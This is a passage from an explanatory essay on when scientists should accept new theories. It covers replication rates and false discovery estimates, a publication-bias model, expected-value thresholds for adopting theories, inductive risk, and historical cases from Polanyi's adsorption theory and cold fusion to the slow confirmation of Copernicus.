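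The rise from 8.8% to 56% corresponds to a likelihood ratio of about 13. At the usual threshold, the ratio for a significant result can't exceed 1 ÷ 0.05, or 20, because a false hypothesis still produces a significant result 5% of the time. Starting from 8.8%, a significant result would leave about a one in three chance that the hypothesis is false, even if the experiment always detected true effects.

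The traders were too hopeful. Their average price was 55 cents, but only 39% of the finished replications succeeded. Putting 0.39 into the equation, with the same likelihood ratio of 13, gives a starting probability nearer 5%.

Statisticians later got a similar figure by a different method, using 73 of the project's studies. They assumed that journals publish every significant result but only some of the others, and estimated how many tests must have been run to produce the published results. They arrived at about 700 tests, of which about 93% were tests of effects that were negligible, or 89% under a different assumption about the size of real effects. Both estimates rest on the same replication project, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. The statisticians also counted tests rather than hypotheses, and a researcher can run ten analyses of one idea and report the one that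 worked.

Estimates of the false discovery rate depend heavily on the assumed share of tested hypotheses that are true. Schneck (2023), in *Are most published research findings false?*, estimated from 35,515 psychology papers that 17.7% of significant results are false discoveries, assuming that half of all tested hypotheses are true. If only 8.8% are true, the same calculation gives about 69%.

A simpler check uses only the direction of the results. If an effect is not real, a repeat should come out in the opposite direction half the time. About 25% of repeats in social psychology did so, which suggests that about half of the published effects were not real. Dreber's group similarly estimated that a hypothesis with one positive result has a 56% chance of being true.

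In the largest recent measurement, *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues tried to replicate 274 positive claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. They counted a replication as successful if the result was statistically significant and showed the same pattern as the original. Of the claims, 55.1% replicated, and of the papers, 49.3%. The rate for papers was 49.0% in psychology (58 papers), 42.5% in economics, the lowest of any field, and 63.1% in education, the highest, but with so few papers per field the differences could easily be due to chance.

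A true claim can fail to replicate, so a replication rate of 50% doesn't mean that half of the claims are false. The replicators used samples big enough to be almost certain of detecting effects as large as the original ones. But the typical effect in the repeats was less than half that size (a correlation of 0.10 instead of 0.25), and a real but weak effect can easily miss the threshold for statistical significance. If every claim were true and every repeat had an even chance of detecting it, the rate would also be about 50%. Tyner and colleagues got rates from 28.6% to 74.8% by applying 13 different definitions of success. *Is a 55% Replication Rate Too Low, Too High, or Just Right?*, a commentary on their work, argues that nobody can call a rate low without saying what rate would be acceptable.

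Commenting on the prediction markets in 2015, the statistician Andrew Gelman made the more basic objection that such hypotheses should not be sorted into true and false. Most psychological treatments probably have some effect on some people, so it is often more useful to ask how large the effect is and for whom. On this view, a figure like 8.8% estimates how often an effect is large enough to matter, and it depends on the cut-off chosen.

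### When many theories fail at once

A drug programme or a psychology experiment tests a narrow claim, and the success rate of narrow claims may be a poor guide to that of general theories. Most compounds that chemists try against bacteria fail, but those failures don't count against germ theory. On the other hand, a general theory makes many claims that all have to hold, which gives it more ways to be wrong. Nobody keeps a register of general theories and their outcomes, so the closest thing to a count comes from episodes in which many theorists tried to explain the same observation.

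In December 2015 the teams that run ATLAS and CMS, two detectors at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, reported slightly more photon pairs with a combined mass of about 750 GeV than they expected. That is six times the mass of the Higgs boson, and the standard theory of particle physics predicts no particle at that mass. The ATLAS excess was 3.9 standard deviations above the expected number. Chance would produce an excess that large at that particular mass about once in 20,000 tries, but the team had searched a wide range of masses, and the chance of one somewhere in the range was about 1 in 50. The CMS excess was weaker and at about the same mass. Particle physicists normally wait for five standard deviations before claiming a discovery.

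Theorists began to post explanations almost at once, and by August 2016 they had written about 500 papers. A typical one proposed a heavy relative of the Higgs boson, plus other heavy particles that allowed it to turn into two photons. Most of these proposals were consistent with everything else physicists knew. That month both teams reported that the bump had been a statistical fluctuation, which disappeared once they had several times as much data.

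About 500 papers proposed explanations for the bump and none was right, but their failures were not independent. Every paper assumed the bump was real, so they all failed when it turned out not to be. Most of the explanations were rivals and would have failed even if the bump had been real. Many were also older ideas with the mass adjusted to fit, and a heavy relative of the Higgs boson, for example, may still exist at another mass.

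This episode did very little harm to physics. Theorists pursued the explanations for eight months, but the community never accepted any of them, and hardly any other work depended on them.

A similar mistake wasted much more research in psychiatric genetics. From the 1990s researchers looked for the causes of depression by choosing a gene whose function seemed relevant and checking whether one version of it was more common in depressed people. The favourite was the gene for the serotonin transporter, the protein that many antidepressants act on. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues reported that, among 847 young New Zealanders, those with a shorter version of this gene were more likely to become depressed after stressful events. Hundreds of papers followed, and some researchers went on to study how the gene had this effect and what it did to the brain.

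In 2019 Richard Border and colleagues tested the 18 genes that researchers had studied most often for depression, using samples of about 62,000 to 443,000 people and analyses they had fixed in advance. They found no clear evidence that the most studied variants in these genes affected depression, either alone or in combination with stress or childhood abuse. As a group, the 18 genes were no more strongly associated with depression than other genes. Searches of the whole genome have since linked hundreds of variants to depression, each with a tiny effect.

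Defenders of the older work objected that studies with very large samples measure depression and stress crudely. Crude measurement could well hide small effects, but the objection is much less convincing for the large effects reported in the early studies, which should have shown up even with poor measurements.

Geneticists studying depression shared the assumption that a single common variant could make a large difference to a person's risk. That assumption lasted about twenty years, while the one about the collider bump lasted eight months, partly because of the kind of data involved. The collider teams were going to publish their new data whatever it showed. Geneticists working with a few hundred patients each could choose among many variants and many definitions of depression, and had little reason to write up the combinations that showed no link.

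### How publication can establish a false claim

In *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, Nissen and colleagues (2016) modeled mathematically what happens when negative results tend to stay unpublished. In the model, researchers test a single claim repeatedly. All positive results are published, but only some negative ones are. Readers start with some opinion of the claim and update it with Bayes' theorem after each published result, without accounting for the unpublished ones. Eventually they become confident enough to accept the claim as fact or doubtful enough to discard it.

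Suppose a test gives a positive result 60% of the time if the claim is true and 5% of the time if it is false. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12, and a negative result has a likelihood ratio of 0.40 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.42. It takes almost three negative results to cancel one positive result. This weighting is right as long as readers see all the results.

Now let the claim be false, and let researchers test it 100 times. On average they get 5 positive and 95 negative results. If only a tenth of the negative ones reach print, readers see 5 positive and about 9.5 negative results, and they multiply their odds by

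12⁵ × 0.42^9.5 ≈ 65

Readers who started with even odds would now be at 65 to 1 in favour of a false claim, although most of the published results went against it. If a fifth of the negative results are published, readers see 19 of them, and the same calculation gives odds of more than 50 to 1 against the claim. Nissen's group likewise found that, with these error rates and strict standards of evidence, a false claim is likely to be accepted as fact unless negative results are at least 20% as likely to be published as positive ones.

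Real publication rates for negative results can be lower than that. Nissen's group cites 74 antidepressant trials that American regulators had on file. Companies and researchers published 37 of the 38 positive trials. They published only 3 of the 24 negative trials as negative, and another 5 in a form that made them look positive.

In the model, demanding more evidence before accepting a claim protects readers only if enough negative results are published. If too few are published, each new paper on a false claim makes readers more confident in it on average, so waiting for more papers makes the mistake worse. When false positives are more common, stricter standards can even make a false claim more likely to be accepted. Delaying acceptance of a theory is therefore useful only if the evidence that arrives in the meantime can distinguish true theories from false ones.

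In the model, true claims are nearly always accepted eventually, except when readers start out so sceptical that one or two chance negative results are enough for them to reject the claim. The bias therefore helps explain why fields sometimes accept wrong theories and why the base rate looks higher in the published record than it is, but it does little to explain why correct theories are accepted late.

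Real readers are probably less gullible than the model's readers, since many scientists know about the bias and discount what they read. The model also leaves out that researchers lose interest in some claims before anyone settles them. Where a false effect can show up in either direction, the errors should partly cancel, because journals will publish results in both directions.

Negative results may also become easier to publish as a claim becomes more popular, since contradicting a common belief is news. When Nissen and colleagues added this to the model, far fewer false claims became accepted. They cite the hypothesis in evolutionary biology that animals prefer symmetrical mates. Early papers all reported strong effects, and papers that found no effect became more common only after the idea was well known. Research on genes for depression followed a similar course, but much more slowly,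 and settling the matter took samples hundreds of times larger than the early ones.

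## Theory risk and the decision to adopt

People who wait for better evidence before accepting a correct theory go without whatever it would have let them explain or do, while people who build on a wrong theory too soon lose that work, as psychiatric geneticists did with the serotonin transporter gene. Whether to accept a theory now or later therefore depends on how likely it is to be right and how much people would lose from each kind of mistake.

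Theory risk has two parts, the chance of being wrong and the loss that follows, and either can be large while the other is small. Le Verrier started his search for Neptune from roughly the distance that Bode's rule gave. That distance was far too large, but astronomers found the planet anyway, so relying on the wrong rule did almost no harm. A chemist may be much less likely to be wrong in judging a batch of medicine safe, but patients can die from that mistake.

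"Theory risk" is a descriptive label, not an established technical term, and is easy to confuse with several other uses of "risk".

### Other kinds of risk

The philosopher Karl Popper used "risky" in a different sense, as praise for theories that forbid so much that an observation could easily show them to be wrong. The online essay *Karl Popper meet the Hydra* explains that a useful theory has to tell us something about the world, which it can do only by making predictions that might fail. Nordström's theory of gravity was risky in Popper's sense because it ruled out the bending of starlight. This prediction also limited its theory risk, since anyone who relied on the theory in 1913 would have learned of the mistake by 1919. A wrong theory can mislead people for much longer when its supporters can explain away every failure, as Newtonians could by supposing that Vulcan was too small to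 see.

In *Rating Growth of Scientific Knowledge and Risk from Theory Bubbles*, the astrophysicist Loeb (2011) describes the risk of a theory bubble, in which a large community of talented physicists spends years on ideas that may have little to do with nature. Loeb was worried about string theory, which had gone three decades without an experimental test. Senior physicists are poor judges of such a field because many have already invested in it, and Loeb compares them to the agencies that gave top ratings to securities whose issuers were paying them. Loeb proposed that graduate students run a website to rate research fields. It would give most weight to spending on experiments and the quality of the underlying theory, because established researchers can more easily inflate the numbers of papers and jobs.

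Loeb is concerned with lost research time, which is a risk of pursuing a theory rather than of accepting it. Loeb also describes a field where the long wait was worthwhile. Theorists began predicting slight variations in the afterglow of the Big Bang in the 1960s, but the COBE satellite did not conclusively detect them until 1992. Young researchers who joined the field then did very well. In 1980, a student would have found it hard to choose between that field and a bubble.

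Inductive risk is a concept related to theory risk. Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, defines it as the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a scientific hypothesis, and credits the term to the philosopher Carl Hempel. Hempel pointed out that a scientist can accept a false hypothesis or reject a true one, and that deciding how much evidence to demand requires judging how bad each mistake would be.

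Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. Suppose inspectors have tested a sample of a drug for a toxic ingredient and a sample of belt buckles for defects, and are equally confident in both batches. They might reasonably ship the buckles and hold back the drug, because a mistake about the drug could do more harm.

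Demanding more evidence prevents some errors but causes others, as Douglas illustrates with experiments on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Researchers compare cancer rates in exposed and unexposed animals and have to choose how large a difference to count as real. If they require a larger difference, they raise fewer false alarms but miss more real effects. Only a better experiment, for instance one with more animals, reduces both errors. A false alarm can lead to needless regulation, and a missed effect can harm people's health.

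Theory risk is the risk of relying on a promising theory that is wrong. It is narrower than inductive risk, which applies to every kind of hypothesis and includes both accepting a false one and rejecting a true one. Theory risk also includes losses inside science, such as wasted research, whereas Douglas is mainly concerned with harm outside science.

People who fund science use the word "risk" in another way. In *Uncertainty and Risk-Taking in Science*, Franzoni and Stephan (2021) call a project risky if its results could vary widely, for better or worse. Nobody knows in advance what it might find, how likely it is to succeed, or what a finding would be worth. Franzoni and Stephan distinguish losses from the resources needed to take part, such as time and equipment, which are spent whether or not the project succeeds, like the price of a lottery ticket. Most failed projects lose nothing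 more, because they leave the field where it was. Funders can therefore sensibly look for research risk, since a few risky projects succeed spectacularly, but nobody has a reason to look for theory risk.

### When to adopt a theory

Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, illustrates the standard rule for decisions of this kind with a frozen lake. Suppose you think the ice is four times as likely to hold as to break. If it holds, you get an afternoon's skating, and if it breaks, you get wet. If you would enjoy the skating as much as you would hate getting wet, you should skate, because the ice is more likely to hold.

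For a theory, let p be the probability that it is right, G the gain from adopting it if it is right, and L the loss from adopting it if it is wrong. If we count not adopting it as zero, the average result of adopting it is

p × G − (1 − p) × L

Adopting is better when this is above zero, which means that p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L. Adding p × L to both sides gives p × (G + L) > L, so the rule is:

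adopt when p > L ÷ (G + L)

The skater's gain and loss are equal, so the threshold is 0.5, and the skater's p of 0.8 is above it. If the loss from a mistake were three times the gain from a success, the threshold would be 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.75.

Now suppose that one candidate theory in 20 is true, which is within the range of the success rates measured for new drugs and psychological hypotheses. Scientists have a test that true theories pass 90% of the time and false ones 9% of the time, so a pass favours the true theory 10 to 1. If they put 2,000 candidates through the test, and then put those that pass through a second, independent test of the same strength, they should expect roughly these numbers:

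| | True theories | False theories | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 100 | 1,900 | 0.05 |
| Passed one test | 90 | 171 | 0.34 |
| Passed both tests | 81 | 15 | 0.84 |

The odds form of Bayes' theorem gives the same answer. The odds start at 1 to 19. The first pass raises them to 10 to 19, a probability of 10/29, and the second raises them to 100 to 19, a probability of 100/119.

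With a threshold of 0.75, scientists should wait for the second test. If they adopted every theory that passed the first test, they would lose an average of 1.6G per theory. If they adopted only those that passed both, they would gain an average of about 0.36G per theory.

Scientists had reason to doubt the 90 true theories that had passed a serious test, because 171 false theories had passed the same test and at the time nobody could tell the two groups apart. A historian who looked only at the true theories would mistake this doubt for stubbornness.

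### When waiting is a mistake

The right decision changes with the numbers. In each row below, every pass still favours a true theory 10 to 1.

| True beforehand | Loss if wrong | Threshold | After one pass | After two passes | Adopt after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 3 × G | 0.75 | 0.34 | 0.84 | Two passes |
| 1 in 20 | ⅓ × G | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.84 | One pass |
| 1 in 20 | 9 × G | 0.90 | 0.34 | 0.84 | Three passes |
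| 1 in 4 | 3 × G | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.97 | One pass |
| 1 in 100 | 3 × G | 0.75 | 0.09 | 0.50 | Three passes |

Under this rule, waiting for a second pass is a mistake when errors do little harm or when the theory comes from a group with a good record. A new treatment for a disease that otherwise kills quickly might belong in the second row, because a patient loses little by trying it if it turns out to be useless.

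The first and fourth rows differ only in the starting probability. Two scientists who agree about the evidence and the stakes can reasonably disagree about whether to accept a theory if one thinks such theories are right a quarter of the time and the other thinks one in twenty. Often neither has much evidence for their estimate. Franzoni and Stephan describe two proposals that a reviewer gives the same 20% chance, one because the method has worked in about a fifth of past cases and the other as a pure guess. Most people prefer the first, although the rule treats the two alike. The probability assigned to a radically new theory is usually closer to a guess.

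The second test also has to be independent of the first. If both depend on the same doubtful assumption, a false theory that passed the first will probably pass the second too. Suppose that, among theories that passed the first test, a true one is only twice as likely as a false one to pass the second. The odds that the theory is true are then 20 to 19, a probability of 0.51, and scientists in the original example should still wait. Early matches between Milankovitch's curve and the ice ages had this problem because they all relied on the same uncertain dates.

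The rule also leaves something out. It compares adopting a theory today with never adopting it, whereas scientists can usually wait for the next test and adopt the theory then. Take the second row after one pass, when p is 0.34 and the threshold is only 0.25. Adopting the theory at once gains an average of 0.13 times G. If scientists wait and adopt it only if it passes again, there is a 0.31 chance that it is true and passes, and a 0.06 chance that it is false and passes. The average gain is then

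0.31 × G − 0.06 × ⅓ × G = 0.29 × G

minus whatever the delay costs. So even here, waiting is a mistake only if the delay uses up more than about half of the gain. The same reasoning can favour a third test in the first row, if the test is quick. The threshold is therefore better understood as a minimum.

Waiting for another test is a mistake when no likely result could change the decision. In the second row, a theory that has passed two tests has a probability of 0.84. Failing a third would lower the probability to about 0.37, which is still above the threshold, so scientists would gain nothing by waiting.

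These calculations assume that nobody can undo an adoption. If scientists keep testing an accepted theory and drop it promptly when it fails, L is smaller and early acceptance is more attractive. But they don't always drop it promptly, and L was large for a mistake that lasted as long as the four-ice-age sequence.

### What the gains and losses are

Nobody can look up G and L for a theory of gravity. Jeffrey thought this meant scientists should not accept theories at all. Suppose scientists find no live virus in a sample from a batch of polio vaccine. Their evidence might be strong enough to justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, so there is no single threshold for accepting that the batch is safe. A general scientific law has far more uses than a batch of vaccine, and the consequences of a mistake differ in each. Jeffrey concluded that scientists should report how probable a hypothesis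 is and let each user decide whether that is probable enough for their purpose.

Rudner had already answered a version of this proposal by arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.8 has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.8, and has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey replied that scientists need not accept hypotheses about probabilities either, but he conceded that science on this model would look very unfamiliar. Textbooks present Maxwell's equations, which describe electricity and magnetism, as laws with no probability attached.

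Jeffrey's objection rules out calculating a threshold for something like general relativity, but a scientific community still has to choose what textbooks teach and what other researchers may take for granted. That choice has consequences even when the theory has no practical use. Hempel suggested judging such cases by the goals of science, which he took to be an increasingly reliable, extensive and systematic body of knowledge. By that standard, the loss from accepting a wrong theory is the research misdirected by it. People can then set stricter or looser thresholds for particular uses, as engineers do when they design bridges with classical physics.

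Philosophers who debate inductive risk mostly disagree about whether moral and social consequences should influence these thresholds. Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025), in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?*, argue that they should not. They think disagreements about evidence are easier to settle than disagreements about social values, so bringing in social values could end scientific debates too early and make the conclusions harder to justify. They add that a statistical threshold is mainly a tool for deciding whether to trust a result, and that scientists accept a theory only after using several methods to rule out the alternatives.

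The argument for delay holds either way, because the losses in it can be entirely scientific. Geologists in 1957 could worry about rebuilding their chronology around a theory that might be wrong without having an opinion about public welfare. Social values are much harder to avoid when a government has to act before the evidence has settled which theory is right. According to *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026), planning under such uncertainty requires attention to values as well as knowledge.

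### Polanyi's defence of the people who rejected him

Michael Polanyi, a Hungarian-born chemist who later became a philosopher, thought the scientific community had been right to resist his theory of adsorption, even though the theory was largely correct and was rejected for decades. In adsorption, gas molecules collect on the surface of a solid, such as the charcoal in a gas mask. During the First World War, Polanyi proposed that the solid attracts molecules well beyond its surface, so that the gas condenses into a film many molecules thick. In his theory, the attraction at any point depended on the distance from the surface, and the molecules in between did not block it.

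The American chemist Irving Langmuir had a different theory, in which the gas forms a layer one molecule thick, held by forces with a very short range. Polanyi hadn't heard of it when he worked out his own. Physicists had recently begun to explain the forces between atoms as electrical, and the molecules nearest the surface should have screened off an electrical attraction. After moving to Germany, Polanyi defended his theory before leading experts, including Einstein and the chemist Fritz Haber, but failed to convince them.

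In 1930 the physicist Fritz London used quantum mechanics to explain the kind of force Polanyi had assumed, one that acts between all atoms and that the molecules in between hardly weaken. Even so, many more years passed before chemists generally took Polanyi's theory seriously. Langmuir's theory remained in use because it works well for gases that bond chemically to a surface, while Polanyi's works better for weaker attraction and for porous solids such as charcoal.

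Polanyi looked back on this in *Science* in 1963 and argued that the mistake could hardly have been avoided. In his view, scientists need a shared view of how the world works, so they have to presume that evidence against it is faulty, even when they cannot yet say what is wrong with it. If they gave every objection equal room, nonsense would fill the journals. In the article's closing passage, which Jones reprints in *Orthodoxy and Dissent*, Polanyi insists that science permits only limited dissent, and that this dissent is "fraught with grave risks to the dissenter". He calls the authority of scientific opinion indispensable, but also says that its dangers are "an unceasing menace to scientific progress".

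In the passage, Polanyi also attacks the philosopher Bertrand Russell, who had written that scientists replaced authority with observation and inference, and that they claimed only that their conclusions were probable. Polanyi replied that a claim of probability is no easier to justify than a claim of certainty, because both go beyond the evidence. His reply is close to Rudner's argument against having scientists only report probabilities.

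People who lose such disputes rarely defend the winners, so Polanyi's opinion deserves some weight. But by 1963 he had had a distinguished career in other branches of chemistry, so it was easier for him to be generous. A scientist whose career ended because of the rejection might have written a different article.

The adoption rule supports Polanyi's verdict for only part of the period. Until 1930 his theory seemed to require a force that physics did not allow, so it had a low probability of being correct and rejecting it was reasonable. London's work removed that objection, which should have raised the probability sharply. Langmuir's theory was successful enough to justify some hesitation, but theory risk does not explain well why chemists paid so little attention to Polanyi's theory for so long afterwards.

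### Disbelief without neglect

Theory risk is a reason not to rely on a theory, and scientists can test one without relying on it. The two-test example shows how different the decisions are. Before any test, a candidate has a 0.05 chance of being true, far below the 0.75 needed for acceptance. Suppose that scientists test it twice and adopt it only if it passes both times. The chance that it is true and passes both is 0.05 × 0.81, or 0.0405, and the chance that it is false and passes both is 0.95 × 0.0081, or 0.0077. With a loss of 3 × G, the average result is

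0.0405 × G − 0.0077 × 3 × G ≈ 0.017 × G

The tests are worth doing if they cost less than about 1.7% of what the theory would be worth if true. Scientists can therefore reasonably disbelieve the theory and still pay to test it.

Jeffrey finds this reasoning in Plato's *Meno*, where Socrates admits he is unsure of some of the arguments but insists that people are better off if they inquire. If knowledge is worth 1,000 times the wasted effort of a failed inquiry, inquiry makes sense even when the chance of success is 0.001.

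Funders can also begin with a small grant, which doesn't require them to believe that the whole plan will work. In 1987 the physicist Francis Halzen proposed using the ice at the South Pole to detect neutrinos, particles that pass through matter almost undisturbed. Franzoni and Stephan report that the US National Science Foundation gave Halzen's team $50,000 in 1988 to find out how clear the ice was. The team expected clear ice about 500 metres down, but it was about 1,000 metres deeper. While looking for a use for the instruments stuck in the bubbly ice above, the team realised it had built the world's most sensitive detector of exploding stars. Money for the full observatory, IceCube, came only in 2000, and in 2018 its scientists reported that they had detected a neutrino from a distant galaxy.

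Doctors had good reason in the early 2000s to doubt that the immune system could be turned against cancer. Cancer vaccines had shown very little effect, and some drugs that stimulated immune cells had made healthy volunteers dangerously ill. Large drug companies weren't interested. The immunologist James Allison kept working with a small company on an antibody that removes a brake on immune cells. American regulators approved it in 2011, and Allison shared a Nobel Prize in 2018. Patients benefited because a few people pursued the idea despite the doubts.

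Disbelief can also lead to neglect. In March 1989 the electrochemists Martin Fleischmann and Stanley Pons announced that they had produced nuclear fusion at room temperature in a table-top device. Many laboratories tried to repeat the result, and most failed. By November a panel for the US Department of Energy had concluded that there was no convincing evidence that cold fusion would provide useful energy. In *Gatekeeping*, Messinger, Metzler and Price (2026) argue that cheap, clean energy would have been so valuable that the panel should instead have asked whether there was convincing evidence against the effect. They disclose that some of them work in the field.

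The two conclusions do differ, and wrongly dismissing such a discovery would have been a great loss. *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022), which also discusses cold fusion, recommends making the importance of such losses as familiar a principle as "correlation is not causation". But a large enough G would justify testing almost anything, and the people making a claim are usually the ones who say how valuable it would be. There must still be some reason to think the claim might be true. The panel also noted that cold fusion would contradict half a century of nuclear physics, which is a good reason to assign a low p.

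The panel's recommendations were fairly close to what the calculation above would support. It opposed special programmes but was sympathetic to modest funding for carefully focused experiments. At a meeting that October, the physicist Edward Teller had likewise called the path to success unclear and improbable, but he wanted the work to continue because any success would be so new.

The field's later isolation is harder to defend. The Caltech physicist David Goodstein, quoted by Messinger and colleagues, described cold fusion in 1994 as a pariah field that published almost nothing in refereed journals. Outsiders no longer read the papers, and insiders avoided criticising one another for fear of helping their enemies, so poor work flourished. In December 1993 Goodstein watched a respected Italian physicist, Francesco Scaramuzzi, tell colleagues in Rome about new experiments that seemed to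 answer the main criticisms. The audience listened politely but took in almost nothing. Most physicists still reject cold fusion, and they may well be right, but once people stop checking a claim, their confidence in rejecting it rests on old evidence.

A theory can be neglected even when nobody opposes it. Slate Star Codex's *Contrarians, Crackpots, and Consensus*, a 2015 blog post by a psychiatrist, describes a very small 1996 study in which choline, a common nutrient, seemed to work very well against a hard-to-treat form of bipolar disorder. Other papers had cited the study 110 times, but the psychiatrist could find no attempt to follow it up. Apparently nobody had argued that the idea was wrong, and it was nobody's job to test it. A study that small is weak evidence, so doctors were right not to start prescribing choline because of it. But researchers could have run a larger trial without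 doctors adopting the treatment first.

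## Why some correct theories take so long to check

Nobody neglected Copernicus's theory. Astronomers across Europe read it after he published it in 1543, and the best observer of the century spent years testing it. Even so, direct evidence that the Earth moves round the Sun arrived only in 1729. Scientists who try hard to check a correct theory can still be held up for at least four reasons:

- The deciding measurement is too fine for their instruments.
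- A prediction fails because of a false auxiliary assumption.
- The theory is unfinished and at first predicts no better than the old one.
- A rival theory predicts the same results.

Copernicus's theory ran into all four. The last one came up again with Einstein's relativity.

### A shift too small to see

Ptolemy, the Greek astronomer whose system Europe had used for fourteen centuries, put a motionless Earth at the centre of the universe. Copernicus proposed that the Earth spins once a day and circles the Sun once a year. If he was right, astronomers look at the stars from widely separated places in January and July, so the stars should seem to shift slightly over the year, an effect called stellar parallax. You can see the same effect by holding up a finger and closing each eye in turn.

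The Greek astronomer Aristarchus proposed that the Earth moves in the third century BC (not the second, as Patel says at one point in the Nielsen interview). Friedrich Bessel made the first convincing measurement of stellar parallax in 1838, and Patel calls the interval a 2,000-year verification loop.

Tycho Brahe looked for the shift repeatedly in the late sixteenth century and found none. His instruments were the best in the world, but they could only detect shifts of about 60 arcseconds or more. Bessel's star moves back and forth by about 0.6 arcseconds, the width of a coin seen from eight kilometres away. Even the nearest star moves by only about 1.5 arcseconds, so Tycho's instruments were about forty times too coarse.

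James Bradley found the evidence of 1729 by accident. While looking for parallax, he discovered that stars swing by up to 20 arcseconds either side of their average position. The Earth's motion tilts the direction from which starlight seems to arrive, just as falling rain seems to slant towards a moving cyclist. This shift is much larger than any parallax, but it was still too small for Tycho to see.

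### False assumptions about the stars

Copernicus's theory does not by itself predict a shift that anyone can see. The size of the shift also depends on how far away the stars are:

shift (in radians) = width of the Earth's orbit ÷ distance to the star

If the Earth orbits the Sun, the stars' apparent positions should shift over the year. Most astronomers assumed that the stars lay just beyond Saturn, where this shift would have been obvious, but nobody had seen it. Copernicus kept his theory and changed an auxiliary assumption, as Le Verrier later did when he predicted Neptune. Copernicus said the stars were so distant that the shift was imperceptible. He was right, but his answer created a new difficulty.

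To the naked eye a star looks like a tiny disk. Its real width is its apparent width multiplied by its distance, and dividing this by the equation above makes the unknown distance cancel:

width of star ÷ width of Earth's orbit = apparent width ÷ yearly shift

Tycho measured the apparent width of a middling star as one arcminute, and knew that its yearly shift was no larger. If Copernicus was right, the star had to be at least as wide as the Earth's orbit. By Tycho's figures, quoted in Blair's *Tycho Brahe's Critique of Copernicus and the Copernican System* (1990), the star would be 7,850,000 Earth radii away and 2,284 Earth radii wide, about 220 times the width he gave the Sun. If the stars were just beyond Saturn, as Tycho believed, the same star would be smaller than the Sun.

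Copernicans had no good reply. Christoph Rothmann, court astronomer at Kassel, told Tycho that an infinite Creator could well have made stars that size (Danielson and Graney, *The Case Against Copernicus*, 2014). The Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner and his student Johann Locher called this kind of answer "laughable" (*The Starry Universe of Johannes Kepler*, 2019).

The telescope did not initially settle whether the Earth orbits the Sun. According to *Regarding how Tycho Brahe noted the absurdity of the Copernican Theory* (2011), the Italian Jesuit Giovanni Battista Riccioli measured star disks about a sixth as wide as Tycho's. His telescope could also have detected a shift in the stars' positions a sixth as large, and he still saw none. Because both measurements shrank by the same factor, the Copernican theory still required stars as enormous as Tycho had calculated.

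Kepler accepted the result. According to Graney in Church Life Journal, Kepler believed that every star was wider than the Earth's orbit, and that all of them were very dim, because together they don't light up the night sky. He used this to argue against Giordano Bruno's idea that the stars are other suns. The leading Copernican of the day defended a true theory with a badly mistaken account of the stars.

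The mistake was to assume that the disks were real. Light spreads out slightly when it passes through an opening, so a telescope with a lens three centimetres wide turns any star, whatever its size, into a disk up to about 9 arcseconds across, close to what Riccioli measured. George Airy published the full theory of these disks in the 1830s, around the time Bessel measured the parallax of a star. That star was about 2,000 times farther away than the distance Tycho had thought absurd.

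Another false assumption ruined Tycho's most ambitious test. In Ptolemy's system Mars is always farther away than the Sun, but in Copernicus's it comes closer than the Sun whenever it is opposite the Sun in the sky. A body's position shifts slightly as the turning sky carries it from one horizon to the other, and a nearer body shifts more, so Tycho could in principle find out which was true. In 1582 and 1583 he looked for a larger shift in Mars than in the Sun, which he assumed from ancient sources to shift by nearly three arcminutes.

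Tycho had no chance of measuring the parallax of the Sun, which is under 9 arcseconds, or that of Mars, which never exceeds about 24. APS's *Copernicus and the Aesthetic Impulse* explains that the solar system was twenty times larger than anyone imagined. In 1584 Tycho reported that Mars's parallax was much smaller than Copernicus required, and took this to disprove the Earth's yearly motion. By 1588 he was saying that the same observations agreed with Copernicus. Blair points out that Tycho had meanwhile adopted his own system, in which Mars also comes closer to the Earth than the Sun does.

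### An unfinished theory

Planets usually drift eastward against the stars, but occasionally each one stops, moves backwards for some weeks, and then resumes its eastward motion. Ptolemy explained this by proposing that each planet moves on a small circle, called an epicycle, whose centre travels round a larger one. Copernicus explained it by the Earth's motion around the Sun. When the Earth overtakes Mars, Mars seems to move backwards, as a slower car does when you pass it.

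Copernicus still assumed, wrongly, that planets move in combinations of perfect circles. Kepler replaced the circles with ellipses more than sixty years later, and Newton explained the ellipses in 1687. (Tao puts Newton a century after Kepler, but Kepler published his third law in 1619, 68 years before Newton's explanation.) The theory lacked the right curves until Kepler and an account of what moved the Earth until Newton.

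In interviews in 2026, Tao and Patel disagreed about whether Copernicus's system was simpler than Ptolemy's. Tao told Patel that it was much simpler but much less accurate. Patel told Nielsen that it was less accurate and no simpler, because Copernicus needed more epicycles. Historians agree with Patel about the number of circles, but they don't support the claim, made by both men, that Copernicus's system was less accurate.

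Gingerich (1975), in *"Crisis" versus Aesthetic in the Copernican Revolution*, counted 18 circles for motion along the zodiac in Copernicus's system and 15 in Ptolemy's. He also recomputed the standard medieval tables and found that they used Ptolemy's original scheme, with one epicycle for each outer planet. The story that astronomers kept adding epicycles to Ptolemy's system, which both interviews repeat in some form, is a myth.

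Counting circles is also an unreliable way to compare the complexity of Ptolemy's and Copernicus's models. Ptolemy had the centre of an epicycle move at a steady rate as seen from an off-centre point, the equant, while Copernicus replaced the equant with extra circles. According to *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, the equant is mathematically equivalent to a great many small epicycles, so counting Ptolemy's circles leaves out some of his model's complexity.

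Copernicus's system was simpler in another way. In Ptolemy's scheme an astronomer could enlarge or shrink both circles of any planet together without changing where it appears in the sky, so the distances of the planets were arbitrary. Copernicus's arrangement fixes them. For an outer planet, Ptolemy's small circle is really the Earth's orbit; for Mercury and Venus, the large one is. Anyone who made that identification could read the distances off Ptolemy's own numbers:

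| Planet | Ptolemy's small circle ÷ large circle | Distance from Sun this implies (Earth = 1) | Modern value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.375 | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| Venus | 0.719 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
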